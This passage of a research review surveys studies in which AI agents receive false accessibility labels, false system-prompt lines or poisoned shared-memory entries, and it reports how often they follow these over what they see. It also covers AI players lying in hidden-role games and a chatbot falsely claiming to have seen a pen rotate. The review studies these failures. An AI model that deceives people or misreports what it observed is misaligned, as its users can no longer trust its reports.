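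Screenshots also go out of date. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on the OSWorld benchmark. They also found that the official scripts for its agents wait from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. A fixed wait can miss updates that arrive late (*WEBSERV*, 2025). An agent that compares the screenshot with the code can catch the error only if one is newer or more accurate than the other.

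### One source changed at a time

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, the screen study described earlier, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how models handle such conflicts. Their benchmark contains 735 questions, or probes, of six kinds.

| Kind of probe | Number | What the structure asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 120 | A wrong label for an element, inserted by the researchers |
| Mobile icons and switches | 50 | That a picture or switch is a text label |
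| Desktop graphics | 60 | That an icon is a text label, or the reverse |
| Live web pages | 225 | Whatever the page's own code contained |
| Possible ghost elements | 250 | That an element is present when it may be absent |
| Visible controls | 30 | That an element is present when it is |

In one web-text probe, the screenshot shows an element labelled "Reservations", while the edited structure gives its label as "Budget Truck". The model chooses between the two labels, and a program scores the choice without using another model, counting the label on the screen as correct.

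The researchers varied one source at a time. Besides the usual steps of a conflict experiment, they tested each model with both sources in agreement. For some probes, they left the structure unchanged and painted a different value onto the screenshot instead. To check whether the editing itself affected the answers, they also repainted the original value in the same place. The models answered at least 99 per cent of these control items correctly.

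### The Perception-Fusion Gap

The study's main measure uses only the probes that a model reads correctly from pixels alone:

Perception-Fusion Gap = (read correctly from pixels alone, then answered from the structure) / (read correctly from pixels alone)

InternVL3-8B, an open-weight vision-language model, correctly read about 107 of the 120 web-text probes (89 per cent) from the screenshot. When it also received the conflicting structure, it gave the structure's value on about 80 of those 107, a gap of 0.75.

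The table shows the gap on web text for all seven models, and how often each model followed the structure across all probes of each of the three kinds. Two human experts did the same task on 40 probes of each kind.

| Model | Gap, web text | Follows structure: web text | Follows structure: mobile icons | Follows structure: desktop graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 79% | 20% | 80% |
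| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.71 | 77% | 2% | 40% |
| gpt-4o | 0.69 | 72% | 2% | 23% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.57 | 61% | 58% | 95% |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.51 | 55% | 4% | 32% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.45 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 | 41% | 4% | 43% |
| Human experts | not measured | 5% | 0–3% | 3% |

All seven models had a clear gap on web text. Statistical uncertainty is considerable because the 120 probes come from only 29 groups of related pages, but even Qwen2.5-VL-7B's interval starts at 0.17. Checking with a tight crop that the models could read the label changed the gap by at most 6 points in the four open-weight models. Results from the painted screenshots were consistent with this. When the screen showed a new value and the structure kept the old one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the new value in 63 per cent of cases, gpt-5.4 in 35 per cent and InternVL3-8B in 13 per cent.

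Icons were an exception. When the structure described a mobile icon as a text label, five of the seven models nearly always followed the screenshot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues infer that models do not simply copy any string that matches an answer. The other two models, gpt-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B, followed the structure on more than half of these probes, even though gpt-5.4-nano recognised 94 per cent of the icons from the image alone.

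OS-Atlas-7B was fine-tuned to operate screens by referring to elements in their structure, and the researchers conclude that this taught it to trust structure. That is plausible for icons, but on web text its gap is smaller than those of most of the general models. The researchers also report no comparison with the same model before fine-tuning, so its other training could be the cause.

The desktop results deserve less weight because many toolbar buttons have both an icon and a text label, and the annotators disagreed about which answer was correct. On the 46 probes where they agreed with the answer key, gpt-5.4 followed the structure 13 per cent of the time instead of 32, and gpt-4o did so 4 per cent of the time instead of 23. Ambiguous buttons therefore explain most of the apparent deference in these two models. The rates for OS-Atlas-7B and gpt-5.4-nano hardly changed.

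### When following the structure would be reasonable

Even an ideal observer could show a large gap. Suppose a model reads nine in ten labels correctly and the structure is right 99 times in a hundred. The structure then adds ln 99 = 4.60 to the log-odds of the answer it supports, while the pixels add only ln 9 = 2.20 to theirs. An ideal observer that knew only these averages would follow the structure whenever the two disagreed, and its gap would be 1. A model that rarely met a wrong structure in training could have learned a similar rule. Five of the models answered 98 to 100 per cent of the web-text probes correctly with a matching structure, compared with 86 to 93 per cent from the screenshot alone, so relying on the structure usually helps.

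Some labels are much easier to read than others, which weakens this defence. An observer should be far more than 90 per cent sure of a large, sharp word, and could then reasonably trust it over the structure. Judging a model by this standard requires knowing how confident it was in each reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recorded each model's stated confidence but left it out of their measurements. The models probably also read more accurately than the figures suggest, because the annotators agreed with the answer key on only 94 per cent of the web-text probes.

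A test with blurred screenshots gives some idea of how far the models adjust to image quality. The researchers blurred the relevant region in 180 probes until Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B scored only 54 and 59 per cent from the image, close to chance with two options. When a correct structure was added, they scored 95 and 100 per cent. When the structure was false, they repeated its value 84 and 92 per cent of the time, which is reasonable when the image is useless. But they still followed a false structure 45 and 72 per cent of the time when the image was clear.

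Both models therefore rely less on the structure when they can read the screen, but InternVL3-8B's rate fell by only 20 points. The six models that Xie and Alanwar tested with markers on a line also adjusted in the right direction but by too little. One objection to the study is that its definition of truth penalises any use of the structure. The blurred probes weaken this objection because a model needed the structure to do well on them.

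The human experts' results are the strongest evidence that the conflict is easy to resolve. The experts followed the structure on 3 per cent of all probes, and in most of their other failures they said they couldn't read a small crop. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no "cannot tell" option. The experts also knew that they had to report the value on the screen, while the models' instructions gave neither source priority. This ambiguity may explain part of the gap, since stating explicitly that the screenshot was authoritative closed most of the gap for gpt-5.4.

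### Live pages and ghost elements

A false label that researchers insert might be stranger than anything on a real page. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a program that visited 38 live websites and looked for differences between the code and the screen. Two annotators could confirm the visible value in 182 of the 225 cases it found, and the researchers tested the four open-weight models on those 182.

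In 140 of the confirmed cases, the difference came from a descriptive label written for screen readers or a title that appears when the user points at an element. The models followed these texts at most 8 per cent of the time. A description such as "close this window" does not directly conflict with the symbol on a button, so it may be easier to recognise as a different kind of information.

The other 42 cases were tickers, clocks and counters whose values had changed. In these cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the outdated value from the code 38 per cent of the time, OS-Atlas-7B 45, Qwen3-VL-30B 76 and InternVL3-8B 88. The models read 94 to 96 per cent of values on live pages correctly from the image, but those figures cover all three kinds of difference, and accuracy may have been lower on small tickers. The 42 cases also come from only 11 sites.

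The researchers did not edit these pages, but their program made the code stale by saving it, letting the page update for a fixed time and then taking the screenshot. An agent that captures both at almost the same time would meet fewer such conflicts. The neutral prompt also did not indicate which source was older. In the experiment with risk readings, Carletti and colleagues found that models usually followed the newer source when both included times, so some of these errors may have occurred because the models lacked that information.

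Ghost elements produced even higher rates. The researchers selected 250 candidates from the Android screens that Li and colleagues had labelled, but two human auditors agreed that only 114 were absent. The models then had to classify each of the 114 as visible or not.

| Model | Says "absent" from the screenshot alone | Says "visible" with the structure added | Switches from "absent" to "visible" |
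|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45% | 99% | 98% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 94% | 93% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 60% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 75% | 19% | 2% |

The last column counts only the elements that a model had correctly called absent. InternVL3-8B is the most convincing case of deference, because it identified most of the absent elements and then reversed nearly all of those answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than chance without the structure, so many of the answers it reversed may have been lucky guesses.

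Qwen3-VL-30B almost never switched, even though it followed the structure more than most models on web text and stale values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that greater size solves one form of the problem but not the other. However, Qwen3-VL-30B belongs to a newer generation than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so differences in training could also explain the result. The result does show that the same model can trust the structure about a word and distrust it about whether an element is present, so trust in structure is not a single trait.

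### From a wrong belief to a wrong click

To find out whether these errors affect actions, the researchers used AndroidWorld, an emulated phone with ordinary apps, and MiniWoB++, a collection of small tasks in a real browser. Each of 726 probes asked the agent to click the element with a particular label. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, with the text and centre coordinates of each. To create conflicts, the researchers swapped the correct element's text with another's in the list, leaving the screenshot and coordinates unchanged.

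When there was a conflict, three open-weight models clicked the element named in the list 80 to 100 per cent of the time and chose the wrong element 91 to 100 per cent of the time. Without a conflict, their error rate was at most 5 per cent. The researchers also carried out some of the taps on the phone, and 25 of the 36 taps whose destination they could verify opened the wrong page.

These rates are much higher than the same models' rates on questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the structure on 41 per cent of the web-text questions, but on 91 per cent of the Android clicks and all of the browser clicks. One reason is that an agent that replies with a number from a list has to use the list, whatever the screenshot shows. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept the model and the Android screens the same and changed only how the agent specified its click. The table gives the results for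 Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| How the agent specifies its click | Errors without a conflict | Follows structure in a conflict | Errors in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% | 50% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 64% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| Text label | 2% | 98% | 100% |

The closer the answer format is to the structure, the more the agent follows the structure. The last row is weak evidence of what the agent believes, because if the software looks up the named label in the structure, an agent that trusted the screenshot completely would give the correct label and still hit the wrong element. The first row is also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 43 per cent of its targets when it answered with coordinates, even when the screenshot and the structure agreed, so some of its clicks in the conflicts probably followed neither source.

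UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, which were trained to point accurately and answer with coordinates, followed the structure in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases where it conflicted with the screen. Aguvis-7B made no more errors when the two conflicted than when they matched. OS-Atlas-7B, which started from the same base model but picks from the list, followed the structure in 96 to 97 per cent of conflicts. The format of an agent's actions can therefore matter more than the model's general ability to read the screen.

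Coordinates did not stop agents from clicking elements that exist only in the structure. When the researchers added an invisible element to the list and asked for a click on it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked its supposed position 84 per cent of the time and OS-Atlas-7B did so every time. The instruction itself named the invisible element, so the agent had no correct place to click, which makes these figures less damning. A careful agent would have reported that the element wasn't on the screen.

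The researchers also compared gpt-5.4's clicks with its stated beliefs on 120 web-text conflicts. It clicked the wrong element in 65 per cent of the 66 cases where it had reported the structure's value, and in 26 per cent of the 54 where it had reported the value on the screen. They conclude that the wrong action follows from the wrong belief. But this is a correlation, and the conflicts where gpt-5.4 reported the wrong value may also have been harder to act on.

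Even when gpt-5.4 read the screen correctly, it did not click the correct element either. In all the remaining cases in both groups, it reported that it couldn't find the element, including 74 per cent of the cases where it had read the screen correctly. This is much safer than clicking the wrong button, but the task still fails.

### A conflict at the first step only

An agent that clicks the wrong button sees the screen again, so it might notice the mistake and correct it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this with browser tasks of up to six clicks. Each of three open-weight models attempted 62 task instances under three conditions. The sources matched throughout in the first condition, and the labels were swapped at every step in the second. In the third, the labels were swapped only at the first step, so everything the agent saw after its first click was accurate.

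| Model | Success with matching sources | Success with first-step conflict | Recovers: one-step tasks | Recovers: longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84% | 29% | 63% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 29% | 43% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 21% | 41% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only attempts in which the agent followed the false structure at the first step. The researchers sorted these by how many steps the same instance took when the sources matched. If it took one step, the agent could still succeed by clicking correctly on its next turn, and did so 41 to 63 per cent of the time. If it took two or more, the agent recovered at most 3 per cent of the time. Pooling the two groups would hide how often agents recover from a mistake on a short task.

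The difference probably depends on the tasks as much as on the agents. In nearly half of the 62 instances, the agent had to press buttons in a set order, and in another 17 it had to find an item in a branching menu. A wrong first click can change what the agent has to do next, or make success impossible. The researchers say the cause is that the agent commits to a branch it can't recover from. The result therefore shows that one false label can make an agent fail a task even if every later observation is accurate. It doesn't establish that the agent kept believing the label, because an agent that noticed its mistake might have been unable to undo it.

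When the conflict appeared at every step, success fell to between 0 and 11 per cent. The first error alone therefore accounted for most of the drop, at least in tasks this short.

### How far the results extend

Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. All three proprietary models come from OpenAI, and the open-weight ones have only 7 to 30 billion parameters. The multi-step tasks consist of simple clicks, and the stale values come from few sites. Models checked the answers for some kinds of probe, although people checked the ghost elements and did the comparison task. OpenAI can also change the models behind the names the researchers used, so it may be impossible to reproduce those results exactly. The researchers therefore base their main claims on the open-weight models.

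No independent replication appears to exist yet. Su and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that agents trust outdated structure over current pixels, but their own agents received only screenshots, so their experiments don't test it. Kang and colleagues built a similar conflict into a live website to recognise different agents by their behaviour. Their page asks a common-sense question and offers buttons whose identifiers in the code do not match the visible answers, so an agent's click can show which it used. Measuring a Perception-Fusion Gap on the same page would also require asking each agent to read the buttons from a screenshot alone.

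## Agents given false information by others in simulated worlds and games

An agent in a simulated world can turn round, walk closer and look again, so it can collect the evidence that would expose a false statement. The agents in the screen tests could look only at what the surrounding software captured for them. Five studies from 2026 give agents false information in simulated worlds or games, but only one deliberately contradicts something the agent can see for itself.

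### A robot and a mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language model control a humanoid robot in a simulated room. The camera never shows the robot's body directly. The room contains three coloured cubes and a mirror without a frame or label. The agent has to find out its own colour, walk to the cube of that colour and announce its choice. At each step the model receives the camera picture and a short history, then replies with a move and a stated belief about its own colour. A run ends when the agent announces a choice or after 100 steps.

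To create a conflict, the researchers changed one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task. Instead of calling the model a robot control agent, the line always gave it the wrong colour, for example "You are a red robot". The agent's task was still to identify its colour using mirror evidence.

Eight models each made 21 runs with the false line and 21 without it. The counts in the table are calculated from the study's success rates for all runs and for completed runs. In the remaining runs, the agent never chose a cube.

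| Model | Right cube, no false line | Right cube, false line | Wrong cube, no false line | Wrong cube, false line | Named true colour at least once, false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
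| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of the eight models without the false line and the worst with it, falling from 19 correct runs to 3. The mirror came into view in all 21 of its conflict runs and stayed in view for an average of 37 steps, up from 22, although the runs were no longer than before. The model therefore had plenty of opportunity to see its true colour, and its 19 earlier successes suggest that it could usually interpret the reflection. Some of those successes may have been luck, since it also chose correctly in 11 of 21 runs without a mirror, where guessing would give about 7, but luck can't explain such a large fall.

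With the false line, the other seven models instead chose a cube less often. Across 147 runs in each condition, runs without any choice rose from 38 to 62, while right choices fell from 70 to 53 and wrong choices from 39 to 32. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that agents often see the relevant evidence but don't reliably favour it when it conflicts with what they were told. For these seven models, that failure looks more like indecision than belief in the statement. They had been instructed to keep exploring while they were uncertain, and a contradiction between the prompt and the mirror is a good reason to be uncertain. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the mirror was in view for about five times as many steps as without the false line. Each model had only 21 runs per condition, so differences of two or three runs mean little for any single model.

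### What the agents said and where they went

Agents often named their true colour without choosing the right cube. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its true colour at some point in 20 of the 21 conflict runs, but chose the right cube in only 7. It chose a wrong cube in 8 runs, and in at least 7 of those it had already named its true colour. Ministral 3 14B had a similar gap, mainly because it often chose no cube. It named its true colour in 16 runs, but chose the right cube in 5, a wrong cube in 1 and no cube in the other 15.

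An agent counted as having stated its true colour if it named that colour once, even if it then went back to the false one. Even by this generous measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named its true colour in only 6 conflict runs, so its statements were usually wrong as well as its choices.

A more direct measure of belief is whether agents revised a wrong answer once they could check it. Agents given the false line named a wrong colour before the mirror came into view in 61 of 168 runs, compared with 14 without it. In 42 of those 61 runs, they named the true colour at some point after seeing the mirror. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in all 11 of its cases, GPT-5.1 in 6 of 12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 8. Models other than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly accepted the statement until they could check it, as an ideal observer would.

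The remaining errors may not be simple over-trust. The false line came from the system prompt, which models learn to treat as authoritative, so the result may not carry over to a claim by a stranger or another agent. Also, an agent that has just read that it is red and then sees a blue robot in the mirror could conclude that the blue robot is someone else. The statement would then have changed how the agent interpreted the observation, without the agent weighing the two against each other. Ziliotto and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook their reflection for another robot, but they don't report how often this happened in the conflict runs. They also don't report whether the wrong cubes had the colour named in the prompt, so it is unknown how often the agents followed the text.

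### The cost of believing one false report

A false belief that guides an agent for days can do much more harm than one that leads to a single bad choice, such as a robot's mistake about its colour. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) measured this harm in a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow. Five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it, and a central ledger accepts or refuses each act according to the true state of the world.

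At a fixed minute, an outside source gave all five agents the same false report about one lot of goods that had never existed. The researchers wrote the report in the form that the agents' rules use to select actions, so any agent that stored it would try to act on the lot. They set the agents' trust in the source to positive in some runs and negative in others. In the remaining runs, the report entered the agents' beliefs without any check. The table shows how many futile acts the report caused in each simulated week.

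| Treatment of the source | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (+0.6) | 961 | 837 | 877 |
| No check | 884 | 992 | 897 |
| Distrusted (−0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ledger refused every one of these attempts, so the falsehood never changed the state of the world. It only wasted the agents' effort.

The experimenters set the level of trust, so the result shows the effects of trust but not how much a model trusts by default. The agents that received the false report were deterministic programs with stored beliefs and fixed rules for acting on them, not language models.

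The programs' rules also explain why they made so many futile attempts. Each refusal contradicted the report, so what the programs were told did conflict with the results of their own actions. But they had no rule for learning from a refusal, so they kept trying until the week ended. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of program formed a false belief on its own and made 813 to 836 futile attempts per run. The figure of roughly 900 therefore measures how often a program repeats a futile attempt in a week, whatever the source of its belief.

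A language model might have given up sooner than the programs did. In another test, Marsden and colleagues replaced the programs with agents based on deepseek-v4-flash and had them compete, without the false report, for a resource someone else had reserved. The programs met 42, 41 and 39 refusals in their three runs, while the language-model agents met 1, 1 and 3. The researchers caution that three runs can't show whether the model stopped because it read the refusals or because it acted at a different pace.

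### What distrust would cost

An agent that distrusts a source avoids its falsehoods but also loses its true reports. The settlement experiment could not measure that loss. In runs without the scripted falsehood, a language model played the outside source and could have supplied true information, but it made no claims in the 266 times the agents consulted it. Negative trust therefore appeared to have no downside, because the agents had no true reports to reject.

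Another part of the study gives some idea of the trade-off. Saboteurs in the settlement cut the supports of a mine face at night, and a tribunal, also a fixed program, later decides why the face collapsed. It can examine tool marks and, in some runs, consult the inhabitants' stored beliefs. When the researchers made the marks unreadable, the tribunal with access to beliefs blamed an innocent person in 60 of 102 cases and never identified sabotage correctly. Without access to beliefs, it returned "unexplained" in all 102 cases.

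The researchers then gave one inhabitant a true first-hand memory of seeing the saboteur act. With the marks still unreadable, the tribunal that could consult beliefs named the right person in 16 of 107 cases, and its false accusations fell from 65 to 55. The tribunal without access still named nobody. Its caution had helped when no one had seen anything, but it now failed to identify the saboteur even when there was a witness. Because the researchers added the memory directly, the result doesn't show how often real witnesses would turn up or how reliable they would be.

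### Accusations by observation and by hearsay

In hidden-role games, language models have to judge other agents' statements for themselves. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts six agents on a map of ten rooms. Five are Geese with tasks to complete, and one is secretly a Duck, which can kill a Goose in the same room. When an agent reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. Each agent sees only the players around it and remembers where it has been and whom it has met. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 played 270 games in various combinations.

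The game engine logs every movement. To check what the players say, a language model splits the discussion into separate claims, and a program compares each with the log. A human checker agreed with 199 of 200 results.

Yuan and colleagues sort the Geese's accusations by the evidence behind them:

- In 45.0 per cent, the accuser's own path through the game gave it first-hand support.
- In 43.4 per cent, the support came from testimony, since another player had already named the suspect in the same meeting.
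- In 11.5 per cent, the accuser had neither.

Accusations are therefore based on testimony almost as often as on observation. Relying on testimony may be reasonable, because a Goose that was elsewhere during a killing may have no other evidence. The share of accusations based on testimony is only a rough measure of trust. An accuser that repeats a name might have come to suspect that player by itself, and the category does not show whether it would have stayed silent without the testimony.

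The differences between models were small. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the Geese, 41.8 per cent of accusations had first-hand support and 48.6 per cent were based on testimony. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 47.0 and 40.8 per cent.

### Lies that the log refutes

The Duck often made statements that were false according to the log. The Geese ejected it in 75.2 per cent of the meetings in which it told at least one such lie. The rate was 58.4 per cent when Claude Opus 4.7 played the Geese, 80.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Yuan and colleagues see the missed ejections as a sign of a gap between the evidence available in principle and what the agents deduce.

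However, the players never see the log. A Duck that lies about which room it was in is safe unless some Goose was in a position to know. Many of the lies may have contradicted nothing that any Goose had seen. The figure should also be compared with the one for meetings in which the Duck told no verifiable lie. If the Geese ejected the Duck about as often after those meetings, the lies would have had little effect on the vote.

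Even a statement that a Goose knows to be false is weak evidence of guilt in this game, because honest players make mistakes. The Geese contradicted their own movements in 15.1 per cent of their verifiable claims about where they had been or whom they had seen, while 22.1 per cent of the Duck's verifiable claims were outright false. The two rates cover somewhat different kinds of claim, but if they are roughly comparable, a claim by the Duck is only about one and a half times as likely to be false as a claim by a Goose. A Goose that starts with five equally likely suspects should then raise its suspicion of a player who makes a false claim from 20 to about 27 per cent, though a lie about being near the body should count for more.

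In some meetings, a Duck's claim must have contradicted what a Goose remembered, but the published rates don't separate these meetings from the rest. The log records who could see whom at every moment, so researchers could find the Geese that had seen a Duck somewhere other than where the Duck claimed to be. Those Geese's votes would show much more about their trust in what they are told than the overall ejection rate does.

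Every agent received its observations as two pictures and a written summary of what it could currently perceive. When Yuan and colleagues removed the pictures from 30 games with GPT-5.5, the agents planned their routes less well but still made the same kinds of false and unsupported claims. The game therefore tests memory and reasoning about observations more than it tests visual perception.

### One witness against several peers

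Researchers could also use the same log to see what happens when several players contradict a single witness. Psychologists call it conformity when the witness yields to the group. Marsden and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of agents conformed to a wrong majority, but a wrong majority does not always contradict something an agent can see. None of the five studies varies how many peers deny a visible fact while keeping the fact equally easy to see.

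Such a test would need to compare the model with an ideal observer, because yielding to peers can be correct. As with copied documents, the peers' agreement should count for much less if two of them are only repeating the first. If an experiment always used three peers and never stated how they had learned the answer, its results could not be used to distinguish excessive conformity from sensible updating.

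### Imposters who avoid being seen

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a game set in the 3D world of Minecraft. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates, who win by completing their tasks or by voting out both imposters. The main analysis labels the imposters' deceptions but doesn't measure what the crewmates come to believe, so it can't show whether witnesses believe what they saw or what others say.

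The crewmates won 105 of 192 games in which either GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B played every role, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the imposters. These outcomes provide only indirect evidence, because the votes may have failed either because the imposters talked witnesses out of what they had seen or because nobody had seen anything.

The behaviour of successful imposters makes the second explanation plausible. The researchers calculated how strongly each of 23 kinds of deception was associated with an imposter win, on a scale from −1 to 1. Taking account of witnesses when killing had the strongest association (0.43), followed by fleeing afterwards (0.41). Fake eyewitness testimony (0.06) and false alibis (−0.02) had little or no association. If an imposter avoids witnesses, the crewmates have seen nothing that could contradict its story. However, the rules explain part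 of this pattern, because imposters can win by killing crewmates.

Imposters can also mislead others through what they let them see. They often pretended to work on tasks so that onlookers would take them for crewmates. In a comparison of models, the three most successful as imposters did this 12.6 times per game, and the three least successful did it 1.9 times. An agent that always trusted what it saw over what other players said would be easy to fool this way. The evidence that pretending to work helps imposters is mixed, since it had no positive association with winning in the 192 games (−0.07). But the tactic shows that an accurate observation can still support a false conclusion that someone else intended.

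The game is also less visual than its setting suggests. Imposters with only a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides a text description of the whole map, including the players' last known positions. A crewmate's memory of seeing someone near a body may therefore come from text supplied by the software.

### A falsehood in shared memory

In these games, the false statements often come from a player with a reason to lie. But when agents share a memory, one may record an honest mistake that the others later read as fact. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams of six agents in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Over six rounds, each agent reads its assigned documents and proposes claims for the shared memory, and all six can read the claims that are accepted. A separate agent, called the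 consumer, then answers a question using only that memory.

The consumer has no document or observation of its own that could conflict with what it is told, so its answers show what an agent does when testimony is all it has. When the store had accepted nothing, the consumer declined to answer in all 1,551 cases, so it wasn't simply inventing answers. When the store contained one false entry and no true alternative, the consumer asserted the falsehood almost every time.

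The table gives the percentage of answers in which the consumer repeated the false value, first with no competing entry and then with a true entry beside it. The second column includes answers that mentioned both values.

| Model | No competing entry | True entry beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 | 60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 16 |

The first column is not strong evidence of gullibility, because if most entries in a store are true, a consumer should normally believe an entry that nothing contradicts. The consumer could still have said that its answer came from a single entry it couldn't check.

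A competing true entry clearly helps, and the second column understates how much. An answer that gives both values shows that the store is inconsistent, and is often the best possible response. When one false entry stood beside a true one, the consumer gave only the false value in 15 per cent of its 160 answers and both values in 29 per cent. With three or more false entries beside a single true one, the share giving only the false value rose to 42 per cent.

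All of these mixed cases came from one kind of scenario, in which two agents first received contradictory evidence and an authoritative source confirmed the truth two rounds later. The true entry may therefore have helped because it was newer or better supported. A competing claim as weak as the false one might have protected the consumer less.

Unlike the consumer, the six team members have documents of their own. In the scenario with contradictory evidence, an agent that has read the truth can find the opposite in the store. Li and colleagues don't report how often such an agent changed its mind, but they did test stopping the agents from reading the store. For Claude Opus 5, claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, while false claims stayed at about 0.5. Access to the store thus led the agents to make many more claims, but not more false ones. Most of the false claims came directly from the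 documents the researchers had supplied.

### Deciding what the store accepts

The consumer repeats almost any claim that nothing contradicts, so its accuracy depends heavily on the rule for accepting claims. Li and colleagues compared several rules. One that accepts only uncontradicted claims from recent sources labelled as authoritative kept the consumer's rate of false answers between 6 and 9 per cent, depending on the model. The rate was 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that still let the consumer answer reasonably often. But the successful rule relies on the label, which is itself a claim about the source. When the researchers reworded a false web page and labelled the copy as an official register, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 70 per cent of cases.

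Other rules require two independent sources. They reliably blocked a falsehood when the second source was a word-for-word copy of the first. When the copy was reworded, it was wrongly counted as independent support, and the consumer repeated the falsehood in 65 to 72 per cent of cases.

Li and colleagues tested whether better detection of copies would solve the problem by giving one rule perfect knowledge of which sources derived from which. The rule rejected every copy, including copies of true claims. When two sources were independent, it accepted 95 per cent of false claims and 90 per cent of true ones. Agreement is more informative on average when sources are independent, but knowing they are independent isn't enough to tell whether both are wrong in a particular case.

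## Agents that set aside their own results

The consumer in the shared-memory tests repeated the store's claims because it had no other information. Other agents make an observation that nobody disputes and then act as if they hadn't made it. These cases suggest a rival explanation for many of the results so far. Perhaps models give too little weight to new observations rather than favouring testimony, and do so whether the observation conflicts with a user's claim, a page's code or the model's own earlier guess.

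Testing a model on the observation alone can't rule this out, because even a badly underweighted observation decides the answer when it is the only evidence. A better test is one where the observation contradicts something other than testimony, such as the agent's own expectation.

### A knife on the table

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands. In one example, the agent needs a knife and the environment shows it one on the table. The agent then thinks it still needs to find a knife and starts another search. Nobody had told it that the knife was missing, so trust in testimony can't explain the mistake.

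Wang and colleagues call this failure to use an observation "observational neglect". They attribute it to belief inertia, an agent's tendency to keep an earlier belief after an observation has contradicted it. To measure a belief, they pause the run, add a yes-or-no question such as whether the key is in the box, and calculate the log-odds of "yes" from the model's scores for the two answers. They then ask the same question without the run's history, which reveals any general leaning towards one answer:

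true belief value = y × (log-odds of "yes" with the history − log-odds of "yes" without it)

Here y is 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Wang and colleagues treat a positive value as a correct belief and a negative value as a wrong one. But the sign only shows whether the history moved the model towards the truth or away from it, so a model with a strong default could have a negative value and still answer correctly. However, in a check on 100 cases, the probe matched 92 per cent of the thoughts the agents wrote next that implied "yes" and 96 per cent of those that implied "no".

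The researchers then probed 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation in its reasoning. Before the agent acted, its belief about the disputed fact was close to neutral. After it acted, but before the result arrived, the belief became strongly wrong. The belief became slightly more accurate after the result, but was still wrong. The agents seem to have formed an expectation of what the action would do and kept it. An ideal observer would have dropped the expectation, since a plain description from the simulator is almost conclusive evidence.

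Wang and colleagues selected these cases because the agents had neglected observations. That selection nearly guarantees a wrong final belief, and it means the cases can't show how often neglect happens. The researchers describe neglect as the predominant failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs, but one can't infer from this what share of all observations agents neglect. The models they trained are also small, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters.

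A long history was not the main cause. When the researchers cut it to the last two turns, which included the contradictory observation, 95 per cent of the cases still showed belief inertia. When they added a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks. The description corrected beliefs that the observation had not, which would fit a preference for testimony. But the description also came last and may have stated outright what the observation only implied.

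### Predictions that survive a picture

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asks several chatbots what happens if he holds a pen horizontally with both hands and lets go of one end. They predict that the free end will swing down. He then does it on live video, and the pen stays level. Asked what happened, ChatGPT answers, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand, so the images they received were usable. Even if a chatbot saw only a few frames and might have missed the release, any later frame would have shown a level pen. Still, this is an anecdote from a video made to entertain.

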